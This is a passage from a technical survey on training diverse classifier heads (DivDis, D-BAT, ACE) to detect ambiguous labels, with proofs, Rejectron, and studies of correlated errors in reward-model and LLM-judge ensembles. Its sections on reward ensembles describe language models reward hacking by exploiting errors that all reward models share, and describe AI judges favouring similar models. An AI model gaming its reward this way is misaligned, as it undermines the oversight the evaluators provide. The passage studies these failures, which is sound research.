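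Agreement among the heads can be falsely reassuring if none of them has learned the intended concept. Suppose that concept is the photograph, and the heads have learned only the digit, house number and garment. These three agree on a quarter of randomly combined collages, and the photograph indicates the opposite label in half of those, so the heads are wrong half of the time when they are unanimous. They disagree on the other three quarters of the collages, so the user would learn that the labels are ambiguous but would have no good head to choose.

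### Shared weights and larger images

The gradient penalty stopped working when the models shared all but their last layer, as DivDis heads do. The models then learned only the digit. This is probably because two models can use separate copies of the digit and still have perpendicular gradients, which is the reason Teney later warned against shared feature extractors. Using separate copies does not reduce the DivDis loss, because that loss compares only the heads' predictions.

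Lee and colleagues also doubled the width and height of the collages. The gradient penalty then found only the digit, even with 16 separate models. The researchers think the method is sensitive to the number of input dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so quadrupling the number of pixels brings gradients closer to perpendicular even if the models have learned nothing new.

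Four DivDis heads still averaged 72.9 percent on the larger collages. Their score on the photograph was 52.7 percent, slightly lower than before, so a lack of visual detail was probably not the main reason they missed it.

### The cost of adding heads

Each new head adds one source loss, so the computation for source losses grows in proportion to the number of heads. The computation for the disagreement loss grows faster because every head has to differ from every other head. F heads form F(F − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four heads and 2,016 for 64.

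With a few heads and two classes, DivDis needs little computation for these comparisons. It runs the shared layers once per image, then calculates the joint probabilities for each pair of heads. Lee and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about twice as long as in ordinary training, mainly because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. The comparisons require much more computation when there are many heads and many classes. With 64 heads and the 65 classes of Office-Home, the DivDis code would calculate 64² × 65², or about 17 million, joint probabilities for every image.

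Rubinstein and colleagues avoid most of this work by comparing one random pair of models per batch. But with 64 models, each pair would be compared only once every 2,016 batches on average.

ACE scales less well with the number of concepts because it considers whole patterns of predictions. With two labels, F concepts can produce 2^F patterns. All the concepts agree in two of these, which leaves 2^F − 2 patterns of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate for more than two concepts as the share of target images on which at least two of them differ. By default, ACE divides the user's lower bound on this rate evenly among the patterns of disagreement. The next table shows the resulting bound per pattern when the user's bound is 0.5.

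| Concepts | Pairs | Patterns of disagreement | Images selected per pattern in a batch of 64 | Smallest batch that gives each pattern one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,022 | 0 | 2,044 |

With ten concepts and an ordinary batch, ACE would select no images, so its disagreement loss would have no effect. The version with a single ranked list avoids this problem, but it favours patterns in which only one head differs from the rest. Suppose ten heads each give label 0 a probability of 0.9. Any particular pattern in which one head differs has a probability of 0.039, while one in which five differ has a probability of 0.000006. ACE would therefore be slow to select images on which the concepts split evenly. Daniels and colleagues define ACE for any number of concepts, but they compare the three methods using pairs of concepts.

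D-BAT trains its models one after another, so a user cannot save time by training them in parallel. The fifth model's penalty compares it with each of the four models trained before it. Benoit and colleagues call a test of D-BAT with 64 models "prohibitively expensive".

A third model is also hard to use in D-BAT when there are only two labels. If the first two models are certain and give opposite labels to an image, the third cannot disagree with both. The loss then pushes it towards a probability of 0.5 for each label, which minimises its average penalty. If the first two models agree, the loss pushes the third towards the opposite label. On digits and vehicles, once there is a digit model and a vehicle model, the loss pushes a third model to disagree with them on ordinary images, such as a 0 above a car, which both label correctly.

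### Labellings that differ but never beat chance

Pagliardini and colleagues say D-BAT is meant to produce an ensemble that is as spread out as possible and covers the whole space of solutions, so that some member is close to the correct solution. But an ensemble can be spread out without containing such a member. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues gives 2n − 1 wrong labellings of the n target images, any two of which differ on at least half of the images, and none of these labellings beats chance.

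The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows have the same entry in exactly half of the columns. The next table shows one for n = 4. Writing +1 as label 0 and −1 as label 1 turns each row into a labelling of four images, and reversing every label in a row gives the opposite labelling.

| Row of the matrix | As labels | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| +1 +1 +1 +1 | 0000 | 1111 |
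| +1 −1 +1 −1 | 0101 | 1010 |
| +1 +1 −1 −1 | 0011 | 1100 |
| +1 −1 −1 +1 | 0110 | 1001 |

This gives eight labellings. Any two match on exactly two images, unless they are opposites, which match on none. If the intended labels are 0011, seven labellings remain, which is 2n − 1. Six of them are correct on two images, and 1100 is correct on none.

The same construction works if the intended labels are not in the table. If they are 0001, for example, reversing the third label in all eight labellings turns 0011 into 0001. This doesn't change which labellings match each other on the third image, so the number of matches between any two labellings stays the same.

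The construction needs a Hadamard matrix of size n, which exists for every power of two. The proposition omits this condition and is false for some other sizes. With three images, at most four labellings can all differ from one another on at least half of the images, but the proposition needs six, including the intended one. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for more classes when the number of classes q is prime and n is a power of q. For example, with three classes and nine images, there are 26 labellings that do no better than chance, and any two of them match on at most a third of the images.

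With 4,096 target images and two classes, 8,191 heads could all disagree as required and still be useless. The proof assumes the network can give the target images any labels while still fitting the source data.

Suppose a head trained on the collages outputs 1 when an odd number of the digit, house number and garment indicate 1. In the training data either all three indicate 1 or none does, so the head fits every source label. On randomly combined collages, it matches each of the four pictures exactly half the time. There are four such heads, one for each choice of three pictures. Their predictions are pairwise independent, so their DivDis loss is zero, the same as for four heads that have each learned one picture.

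Even if a user trained eight heads and obtained all four single-picture rules and all four odd-number rules, pairwise independence would not distinguish the two kinds. The user is protected because a network can probably learn to follow one picture more easily than to combine three in this way. Benoit and colleagues similarly conclude from their proposition that the heads must be biased towards concepts that generalise, and that the network and its pretraining must supply that bias.

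### Experiments with up to 64 heads

Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra heads could make up for a less suitable network. For each method and data set, they trained up to five heads on the second-best network. The table gives the best head's accuracy in percent, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC. The last column gives the most suitable network's result with only two heads.

| Data, method and network | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | Best network, 2 heads |
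|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, supervised ViT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 67.7 |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, ViT-MAE | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 79.2 |
| Office-Home, DivDis, supervised ResNet50 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 70.7 |

The largest gain was 2.3 points, for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, where scores varied between runs by much more than that. Adding models cannot lower D-BAT's best score, because the earlier models don't change. On Waterbirds-CC, its third, fourth and fifth models were clearly worse, with worst-group accuracies of 45.0, 45.5 and 44.5 percent. This is consistent with the problem with adding a third model when there are only two labels, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

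They also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the supervised ResNet50. The best head's worst-group accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. Their preliminary explanation is that with more than about eight heads, training doesn't reduce the disagreement loss well because the loss averages over all pairs of heads.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. Benoit and colleagues' objective sums the source losses but averages the disagreement loss over pairs of heads. Each of K heads appears in 2/K of the pairs, which is every pair when there are two heads but only 1/32 of them when there are 64. With 64 heads, the pressure on each head to differ is therefore much weaker relative to its own source loss. If two of the 64 heads were identical and all other pairs were independent, the average mutual information would be only 0.0003, compared with 0.69 if there were just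 two heads and they were identical. Benoit and colleagues suggest using the maximum over pairs, which would remain at 0.69, but they did not test it.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about labels that fit many concepts. Waterbirds-CC has one known rival concept, so a third head has no other known concept to learn. The collages are a better test. On them, using four DivDis heads instead of two raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 73.5 percent.

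### Whether the useful concepts are few and simple

Defenders of these methods can reply that users don't need to cover every possible labelling, because people tend to label with concepts that a network can learn fairly easily, and any task may have only a few of these. Benoit and colleagues note that two heads were enough in most of the experiments in the papers that introduced DivDis and D-BAT.

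The 20 linear heads that Lee and colleagues trained on points in a plane show how well this can work. The lines that fit the source labels differ only in angle, over a 90-degree range, and the heads covered all of it. Twenty evenly spaced lines would be less than 5 degrees apart, so any line in the range would be within about 2.4 degrees of one of them. If the correct boundary were vertical, a line tilted by that much would mislabel only about 1 percent of the square.

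Lee and colleagues trained two, three and five heads in a version with three input coordinates. The DivDis heads tended to specialise in different coordinates, while independently trained models used a roughly equal mixture of all three. DivDis can therefore separate more than two features when the inputs are simple.

But the number of heads needed for coverage grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. If a boundary had ten independent angles instead of one, a grid with 20 values for each angle would need 20¹⁰ heads, or about 10 trillion. Heads for images can be useful only if training strongly favours a small part of the space of possible boundaries.

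The intended concept may not lie in that part. Teney and colleagues argue that the more complex a task is, the more likely the data are to contain accidental patterns simpler than the concept to be learned. In the collages, the photograph is the hardest picture to learn, and both methods recovered it least well. If it were the intended concept, the first few heads would learn the simpler pictures instead. Training more heads would then be reasonable, and choosing among them need not take many more target labels. But the disagreement loss would have to keep working as the number of heads grew.

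### Many accurate models at a lower cost

Recent work has greatly reduced the compute needed to train a large group of models. *Many Ways to be Right* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains 10 to 25 classifiers that are similarly accurate but rely on different concepts. Each classifier predicts a list of named concepts and then uses them to predict the class. For one photograph of a tiger, some models relied mainly on "orange" or "stripes", while another relied on "meat".

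All the models share one frozen, pretrained network. Each has its own adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers, and its own final classifier. The loss counts the errors of the worst model, so that none falls behind, and rewards differences between the models' predicted concepts. Sharing the network did not make the models converge on the same concepts, perhaps because the adapters let them differ in every layer, although in practice they differed mostly in the last few.

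Ten of these models needed 2.9 GB of memory and 2.9 million trainable parameters on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1 GB and 217.2 million for ten separately trained networks. Part of the memory saving comes from storing only one model's intermediate results at a time and recalculating them when necessary. Memory use then hardly grows with the number of models, but computation still grows because every model has to process every image.

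Feng and colleagues measured how much each concept contributed to a model's predictions and found that their models used concepts very differently. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of reliance, the average similarity between models was 0.03, compared with 0.77 for separately trained networks. Yet two of their models disagreed on only 1.3 percent of test images on average, about half the rate for separately trained networks. A detector that compared only the answers would have missed most of the variety. However, the test images were ordinary, and the models might disagree more on a target set where the concepts conflict.

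The method also needs concept labels for the training images. Feng and colleagues generated the CIFAR-10 labels automatically with CLIP. This reduces human work, but the method cannot name a concept as an alternative if it is missing from the list. When they increased the number of models from 10 to 25 on CIFAR-10, accuracy held steady while the models' concept representations became slightly more alike. On bird photographs, the similarity in how models used concepts stayed stable up to 25 models. Feng and colleagues conclude that the data set limits how many distinct models are available. A user who doesn't know the number of concepts might therefore add models until they start to resemble one another, although this would not prove that the group includes the intended concept.

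*DIVERSE* further reduces the computation needed for training. It adds layers that adjust a pretrained network's features, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for different settings of those layers, without retraining the network or calculating gradients. On handwritten digits, small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, it found multiple variants that were accurate but made different predictions. Such a search could supply many candidate concepts. But all the variants start from the same network, so they may be unable to recover a concept that it has discarded. Different predictions alone also do not show that two variants rely on different concepts.

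## Reward-model ensembles and agreement that proves too little

Under strict conditions, if all the heads give the same answer on every target input, then the labels provably left no ambiguity. Trained networks rarely meet those conditions, so a user who draws this conclusion from agreement may be wrong. Some of the best-documented failures come from ensembles of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers.

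### When unanimous answers must be correct

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, wanted a program that either answers correctly or outputs "don't know". Their program translates questions about geography into database queries, and it has to learn from examples which words correspond to which parts of a query.

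Let C be the set of all mappings in some chosen family that reproduce every training example. The program answers a new question only if every mapping in C gives the same output. If the family contains the true mapping and the examples contain no errors, the true mapping is in C, so any unanimous output is correct. The proof assumes nothing about where new questions come from, so they can be very different from the training examples.

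If the program has seen the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", four mappings fit, because the idea of a city could come from either "cities" or "in", and the idea of area from either "area" or "of". But all four give the same query for "area of Ohio". Trained on 600 questions from a standard set of 880 and tested on the other 280, the program produced complete queries for 59 percent of the test questions and made no mistakes, even though real questions violate some of its assumptions.

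The program doesn't need to list every mapping in C. Khani and colleagues also describe a version with real-valued mappings, where the average of any two mappings in C is also in C. In this version, comparing two suitably random mappings is enough. If any mappings in C disagree about an input, the chance that the two outputs are exactly equal is zero.

A detector with just two heads can miss ambiguous inputs because classifiers output one of a few labels, so two of them can easily agree by chance. Suppose 10 percent of the classifiers that fit the source data would label a certain image 1 and the rest would label it 0. Two of these classifiers chosen at random would agree on that image 82 percent of the time.

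### How each condition can fail

Exactly four rules that use only the digit and the vehicle fit the source labels. One follows the digit, another follows the vehicle, the "both" rule outputs 1 only for a 1 above a truck, and the "either" rule outputs 1 if the digit is a 1, the vehicle is a truck, or both. All four label a 0 above a car as 0, by day or by night, so that label is right if one of them is the intended concept. The next table shows how unanimous answers can be wrong when one of the conditions fails.

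| Failed condition | Example | New image | Unanimous answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true concept is in the family | The labeller meant the vehicle's colour, and all source cars were red and all source trucks blue | 0 above a blue car | 0 | 1 |
| The labels are clean | The labeller meant the vehicle but mislabelled one source image of a 0 above a truck as 0, which rules out "vehicle" and "either" | 0 above a truck | 0 | 1 |
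| Every fitting rule is considered | The labeller meant the vehicle, and the only two heads learned "digit" and "both" | 0 above a truck | 0 | 1 |

Khani and colleagues' method can handle a limited number of wrong labels by keeping every mapping that contradicts at most a set number of examples. In the table's second example, allowing one error would bring back the vehicle rule, and the rules would then disagree about a 0 above a truck. The drawback is that the program outputs "don't know" more often, because a larger set of mappings agrees on fewer inputs.

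A small set of trained heads always leaves out some of the rules that fit. If two heads learned different rules chosen at random from the four, they would wrongly agree on a 0 above a truck one time in six. Ordinary training does worse because both heads would learn the digit.

### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

A disagreement loss replaces random choice with a search. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove what such a search could guarantee if it were perfect. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. It then looks through the hypothesis class for the classifier c with the highest value of

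(share of test inputs on which c and h differ) − (n + 1) × (share of training examples on which c and h differ).

Disagreeing with h on one training input lowers c's score by more than c could gain by disagreeing with h on every test input. So if h fits all the training labels, c must fit them too. Rejectron declines to classify the inputs on which c and h disagree, then searches again on the remaining inputs. It stops when no classifier in the class gains more than a small number ε, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

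The guarantee holds because the true function is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already rejected, the true function would contradict h on all of these errors, and the search would continue. D-BAT's worst-case argument relies on the same fact, but D-BAT trains a network to find the second classifier, and training may miss the one that disagrees most.

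An algorithm could avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so Goldwasser and colleagues also limit how often Rejectron rejects new inputs that resemble the source data. Their bound depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With n training and n test inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, neither the error rate nor this rejection rate exceeds

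√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For a simple class with VC dimension d = 10 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 17 percent with 10,000 examples and 5 percent with 150,000. A network that can fit arbitrary labels on all n of its training images has a VC dimension of at least n, so the bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best classifier in the class misclassifies a fraction η of the data, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8). With 2 percent noise, that limit is 5 percent.

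Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on handwritten letters. The training letters were all lower-case, and half of the test letters were capitals. They trained a model to tell training letters from test letters and rejected whatever clearly looked like a test letter. This worked well and rejected mostly capitals. But the model was detecting which dataset a letter came from. The experiment did not search for a second way of reading the labels, so it is little evidence that such a search works with neural networks.

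### Reward models that agree about bad answers

Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the probability it assigns to answer 2 being better is σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If the scores reward something other than quality, the language model can exploit the mistake. This is known as reward hacking.

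An ensemble of reward models resembles a set of heads. The human choices are the source data, and the language model's new answers are like a target set. But training keeps changing these answers, moving them towards whatever the ensemble scores highly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference labels, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. Some of their five-model ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds, while others combined models that shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

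The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data, but they diverged on new answers. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one 57 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40 percent if they did not. The labels therefore left much of how the models would judge new answers undetermined, and random variation in training revealed some of this ambiguity without any disagreement loss.

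Ensembles helped when Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3 percent with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0 percent with a pretraining ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the others and might share some of their errors. A separate language model used as a judge also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking when the original language model was trained on the scores.

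Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble, so averaging could not remove them. The next table shows how the language model's answers changed when it trained on the average score of a pretraining ensemble.

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Replying as a helpful assistant | About 50% of replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the post |
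| Summarising news accurately | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

Labellers of the assistant's replies did not favour lists, which were about equally common in the replies they preferred and the ones they rejected. They favoured longer summaries of Reddit posts, but only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers so far from the labelled examples that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

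They found these errors by comparing the language model's answers with the answers people had preferred. Arbital suggests a similar check for ambiguous labels, in which one generates examples of the learned concept and looks for differences from the real positive examples. This kind of check can expose an error that all the heads share, because it does not depend on the heads disagreeing.

### Ensembles and reward hacking since 2025

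All the reward models in that experiment had the same architecture, so models from different developers might have made more varied mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward for a solution to a school mathematics problem was the average log-probability that the four models assigned to "Yes" when judging it. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

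Ensembles also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an imperfect reward still improves true quality if that reward is close enough to the true one. It also derives how quickly averaging over more reward models brings the reward closer to the true one. But averaging removes only errors that differ between models, so if every model gives answers formatted as lists two extra points, the average will too.

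Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose J judges each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ. If no judge is systematically stricter than the others, then

variance of the average score's error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the judges' average squared distance from their mean score. Its expected value and the error variance of the mean score add up to σ², the error variance of each judge. With four judges and σ² = 1, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 increases the error variance of the mean from 0.25 to 0.925 and reduces the expected disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075. A user who sees only the scores doesn't know σ², so low disagreement could mean that the judges are accurate or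 that they share their errors.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias. Suppose four judges all give a long answer 8 points. The answer might deserve 8, or it might deserve 5 and every judge might add 3 points for length. The scores, and any statistic calculated from them, are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside information about quality.

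In a comparison of real judges with a held-out model, an ensemble of four was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. In another test, five judges scored 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. The attempt with the highest average score was correct on only 10 percent of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than with single judges, although 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct attempt. The model that wrote the attempts was very weak, so these figures may not apply to stronger ones.

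### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
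| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared their wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added only about 2 points.

One innocent explanation is that accurate models fail mainly on difficult questions, where one wrong option is especially tempting. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

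κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65 percent, of the questions. If they agree on 75 percent, κ is 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

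They also had nine language models judge other models' answers, and every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model, for example, judged a smaller Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

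*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same effect in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The next table gives results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
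|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All of these together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight models hardly changed the correlation among the six commercial models. More independence doesn't guarantee better answers. The mixed group was equivalent to the largest number of independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

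Numerical estimates from different models also share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key accounted for little of the shared error.

Unanimity can be much more informative than a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3 percent accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6 percent of the time. A user who checked every question with a split vote would have found almost all the errors.

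Unanimity among fewer models can be less reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which all four GPT and Claude models were wrong on the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions, although they did not always choose the same wrong option.

The number of possible answers also affects how much agreement proves. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that high agreement can be wrong only when most of the answers fall on one particular wrong option. If the errors always split evenly between two wrong options, neither can receive more than half of the answers, so any answer with more than half must be right. Tasks with two labels, such as the digit and vehicle images, have only one wrong answer, so all the errors fall on it and no level of agreement rules out a mistake.

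### Models that nobody trained to disagree

None of these reward models or language models was trained with a disagreement loss. Each learned separately to give good answers or scores, so the results describe ordinary ensembles. They show that models with different seeds, architectures or developers often still have large shared errors, but they don't show how often DivDis, D-BAT or ACE heads would agree on a wrong answer.

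The questions also differ, because a legal question has a correct answer that a model may get wrong, whereas the source data don't determine how to label a 0 above a truck. Language models can share a misconception because they learned from similar text, even if no one would call their training labels ambiguous.

A disagreement loss might have helped with the lists. The preference data did not clearly favour them, so one head could have stopped rewarding lists without fitting the human choices less well. The loss would probably help less with errors that the labels support. If people consistently preferred longer summaries even when these were no better, every head that fitted their choices would have to reward length to some extent.

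### How much agreement should count

A defender of disagreement methods can reply that agreement can be useful evidence without being proof. If training pushed the heads hard to differ and they still agreed, a rival concept is less likely. How much less likely depends on how often the heads would have disagreed if there had been a rival.

Let r be the probability, before training, that a rival concept fits the labels and conflicts with the intended one on inputs that matter to the user. Let s be the probability that the heads split on the target set if such a rival exists, and f the probability that they split if none exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rival after the heads agree is

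r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

The next table uses invented values for s and f and assumes that r is 50 percent.

| Illustrative case | s | f | Chance of a rival if the heads agree | Chance of a rival if they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 5% | 2% | 49% | 71% |
| Partly effective disagreement training | 60% | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| Very effective disagreement training | 90% | 20% | 11% | 82% |
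| Disagreement forced almost everywhere | 99% | 95% | 17% | 51% |

In the ordinary ensemble, agreement hardly changes the estimate, because the heads would probably have agreed anyway. The reward models' agreement about lists was weak evidence for the same reason. Agreement becomes informative when the heads have been trained very effectively to disagree. But if the loss forces them to disagree in almost every case, their disagreement provides almost no information.

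For s to be high, the target set must contain conflicts, a head must be able to learn the second concept, and training must find it. If the chances of these are 90, 80 and 70 percent, each given the ones before, s is about 50 percent. With f at 20 percent, agreement then lowers the chance of a rival from 50 to 38 percent.

Repeating the training can strengthen the evidence, but only if the runs can fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival exists, each run has a 50 percent chance of splitting if it does, and there are no false alarms. If the runs are independent, five runs without a split lower the chance of a rival to 3 percent. But suppose that in 20 percent of the cases with a rival, no run can split, perhaps because the target set contains no conflicts. If each run still has a 50 percent chance of splitting across all cases with a rival, five runs without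 a split leave a 17 percent chance of a rival, and further runs can never lower it below 16.7 percent.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a similar limit for groups of language models, the "shared-error floor". This is the probability that all the models give the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect.

A user could estimate s by planting a known rival. For example, they could add a small coloured mark to every source image labelled 1, add the same mark to target images at random, and count how often the heads split between the mark and the original concept. The estimate would apply only to rivals that are about as easy to learn as the mark.

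## Tuning on bird photographs and the target labels it uses

Training heads to disagree requires choosing how much weight to give the disagreement, when to stop training and which head to keep. Disagreement methods are meant for users who have labels only for the source data, but in published experiments researchers often made these choices using information about the target data. They usually didn't count that information among a method's requirements.

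| Decision | Example of target information | Counted as target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| What the unlabelled set contains | Lee and colleagues sampled chest X-rays so that half showed a drain | no |
| Assumed class balance | the proportions p(y) in DivDis, if the user takes them from the target set | no |
| Weight on disagreement | Pagliardini and colleagues chose α by accuracy on labelled target images | no |
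| Length of training | Benoit and colleagues chose between 30 and 100 passes through the data for D-BAT by validation accuracy | no |
| Which head to keep | Lee and colleagues label 16 target images | yes |
| Which score to report | Benoit and colleagues report the head that does best on the test labels | no |

The class balance seems to matter least. On six tasks with complete correlation, adding a class-balance term changed DivDis's worst-group accuracy by between −0.8 and +6.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest using the source set's class proportions if the target set's are probably similar, which requires no other information about the target set.

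### Labels for choosing a head

DivDis uses 16 target labels by default to choose between two heads. Lee and colleagues also tried between 4 and 128 labels on Waterbirds-CC and on celebrity faces with complete correlation. They compared DivDis with two methods given the same number of labelled target images. One was ordinary training with extra images that broke the correlation. The other was Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

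DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both other methods with 128, but each side had an advantage. The other methods received images already sorted by bird and background, while only DivDis trained on the unlabelled target set.

The labels used to choose a head explain little of DivDis's success, since they help only if training has already produced a head that performs well. On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8 percent. Using target labels to choose between the two networks raised this to 36.0 percent, while DivDis reached 82.4 percent.

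### How many labels are enough

In active querying, the user labels the target images on which the heads differ most, rather than a random sample as in random querying. On the digit and vehicle images, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying needed about 32.

Suppose one head follows the digit perfectly and the other follows the vehicle. Only a label on a mixed pair can distinguish them, and m random images include at least one mixed pair with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m, where r is the mix rate. If r is 0.5, five random images have a 97 percent chance of including one. If r is 0.1, the user must label 29 for a 95 percent chance. An active query selects a mixed pair directly, so one label is enough at either rate.

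Real heads make mistakes, so a single label may favor the worse head. If the better head is right on 70 percent of the disputed images, it will win a vote over 16 of them about 93 percent of the time and tie about 5 percent of the time. This assumes the 16 images are typical of the disputed ones, but active querying selects the most extreme disagreements, some of which may be noisy images that waste a label.

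Lee and colleagues' formula for the number of random labels, m = 2(log 2K − log δ)/Δ², follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Here Δ is the gap in error rate between the two best heads. The chance that a head's error rate on m random labels differs from its true error rate by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one of K heads is at most K times that bound, and setting 2K exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to the accepted risk δ gives m.

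For perfect digit and vehicle heads at a mix rate of 0.1, Δ is 0.1. With two heads and a 5 percent risk, the formula gives about 876 labels, although 29 are enough. The formula overestimates because it allows for large random errors in both heads' scores, while these heads err only where they disagree. With 16 random labels, it guarantees a 95 percent chance of success only if the error rates differ by at least 74 percentage points. It does not cover active queries because they are not a random sample.

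Active querying loses some of its advantage when a user is also tuning the loss weights. The disputed images depend on the trained heads, so each new setting can require new labels. Trying 16 settings with 16 queries each could take 256 labels. A random sample can be labelled once and used for every setting. Sixteen settings with two heads each give 32 candidates, but the formula depends on the number of candidates, K, only through its logarithm. For the same gap Δ, choosing among 32 takes about 1.6 times as many labels as choosing between two.

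*BARACK* (2022), a paper on training with a few examples labelled by group (such as a combination of bird and background), warns against tuning on results averaged over runs that use different labelled examples. In Waterbirds, which has four groups, a run with eight labelled examples per group uses 32 labels. Three runs with separate samples use 96, so settings chosen from their average depend on more labels than the 32 reported.

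### Whether source accuracy is enough to set the weights

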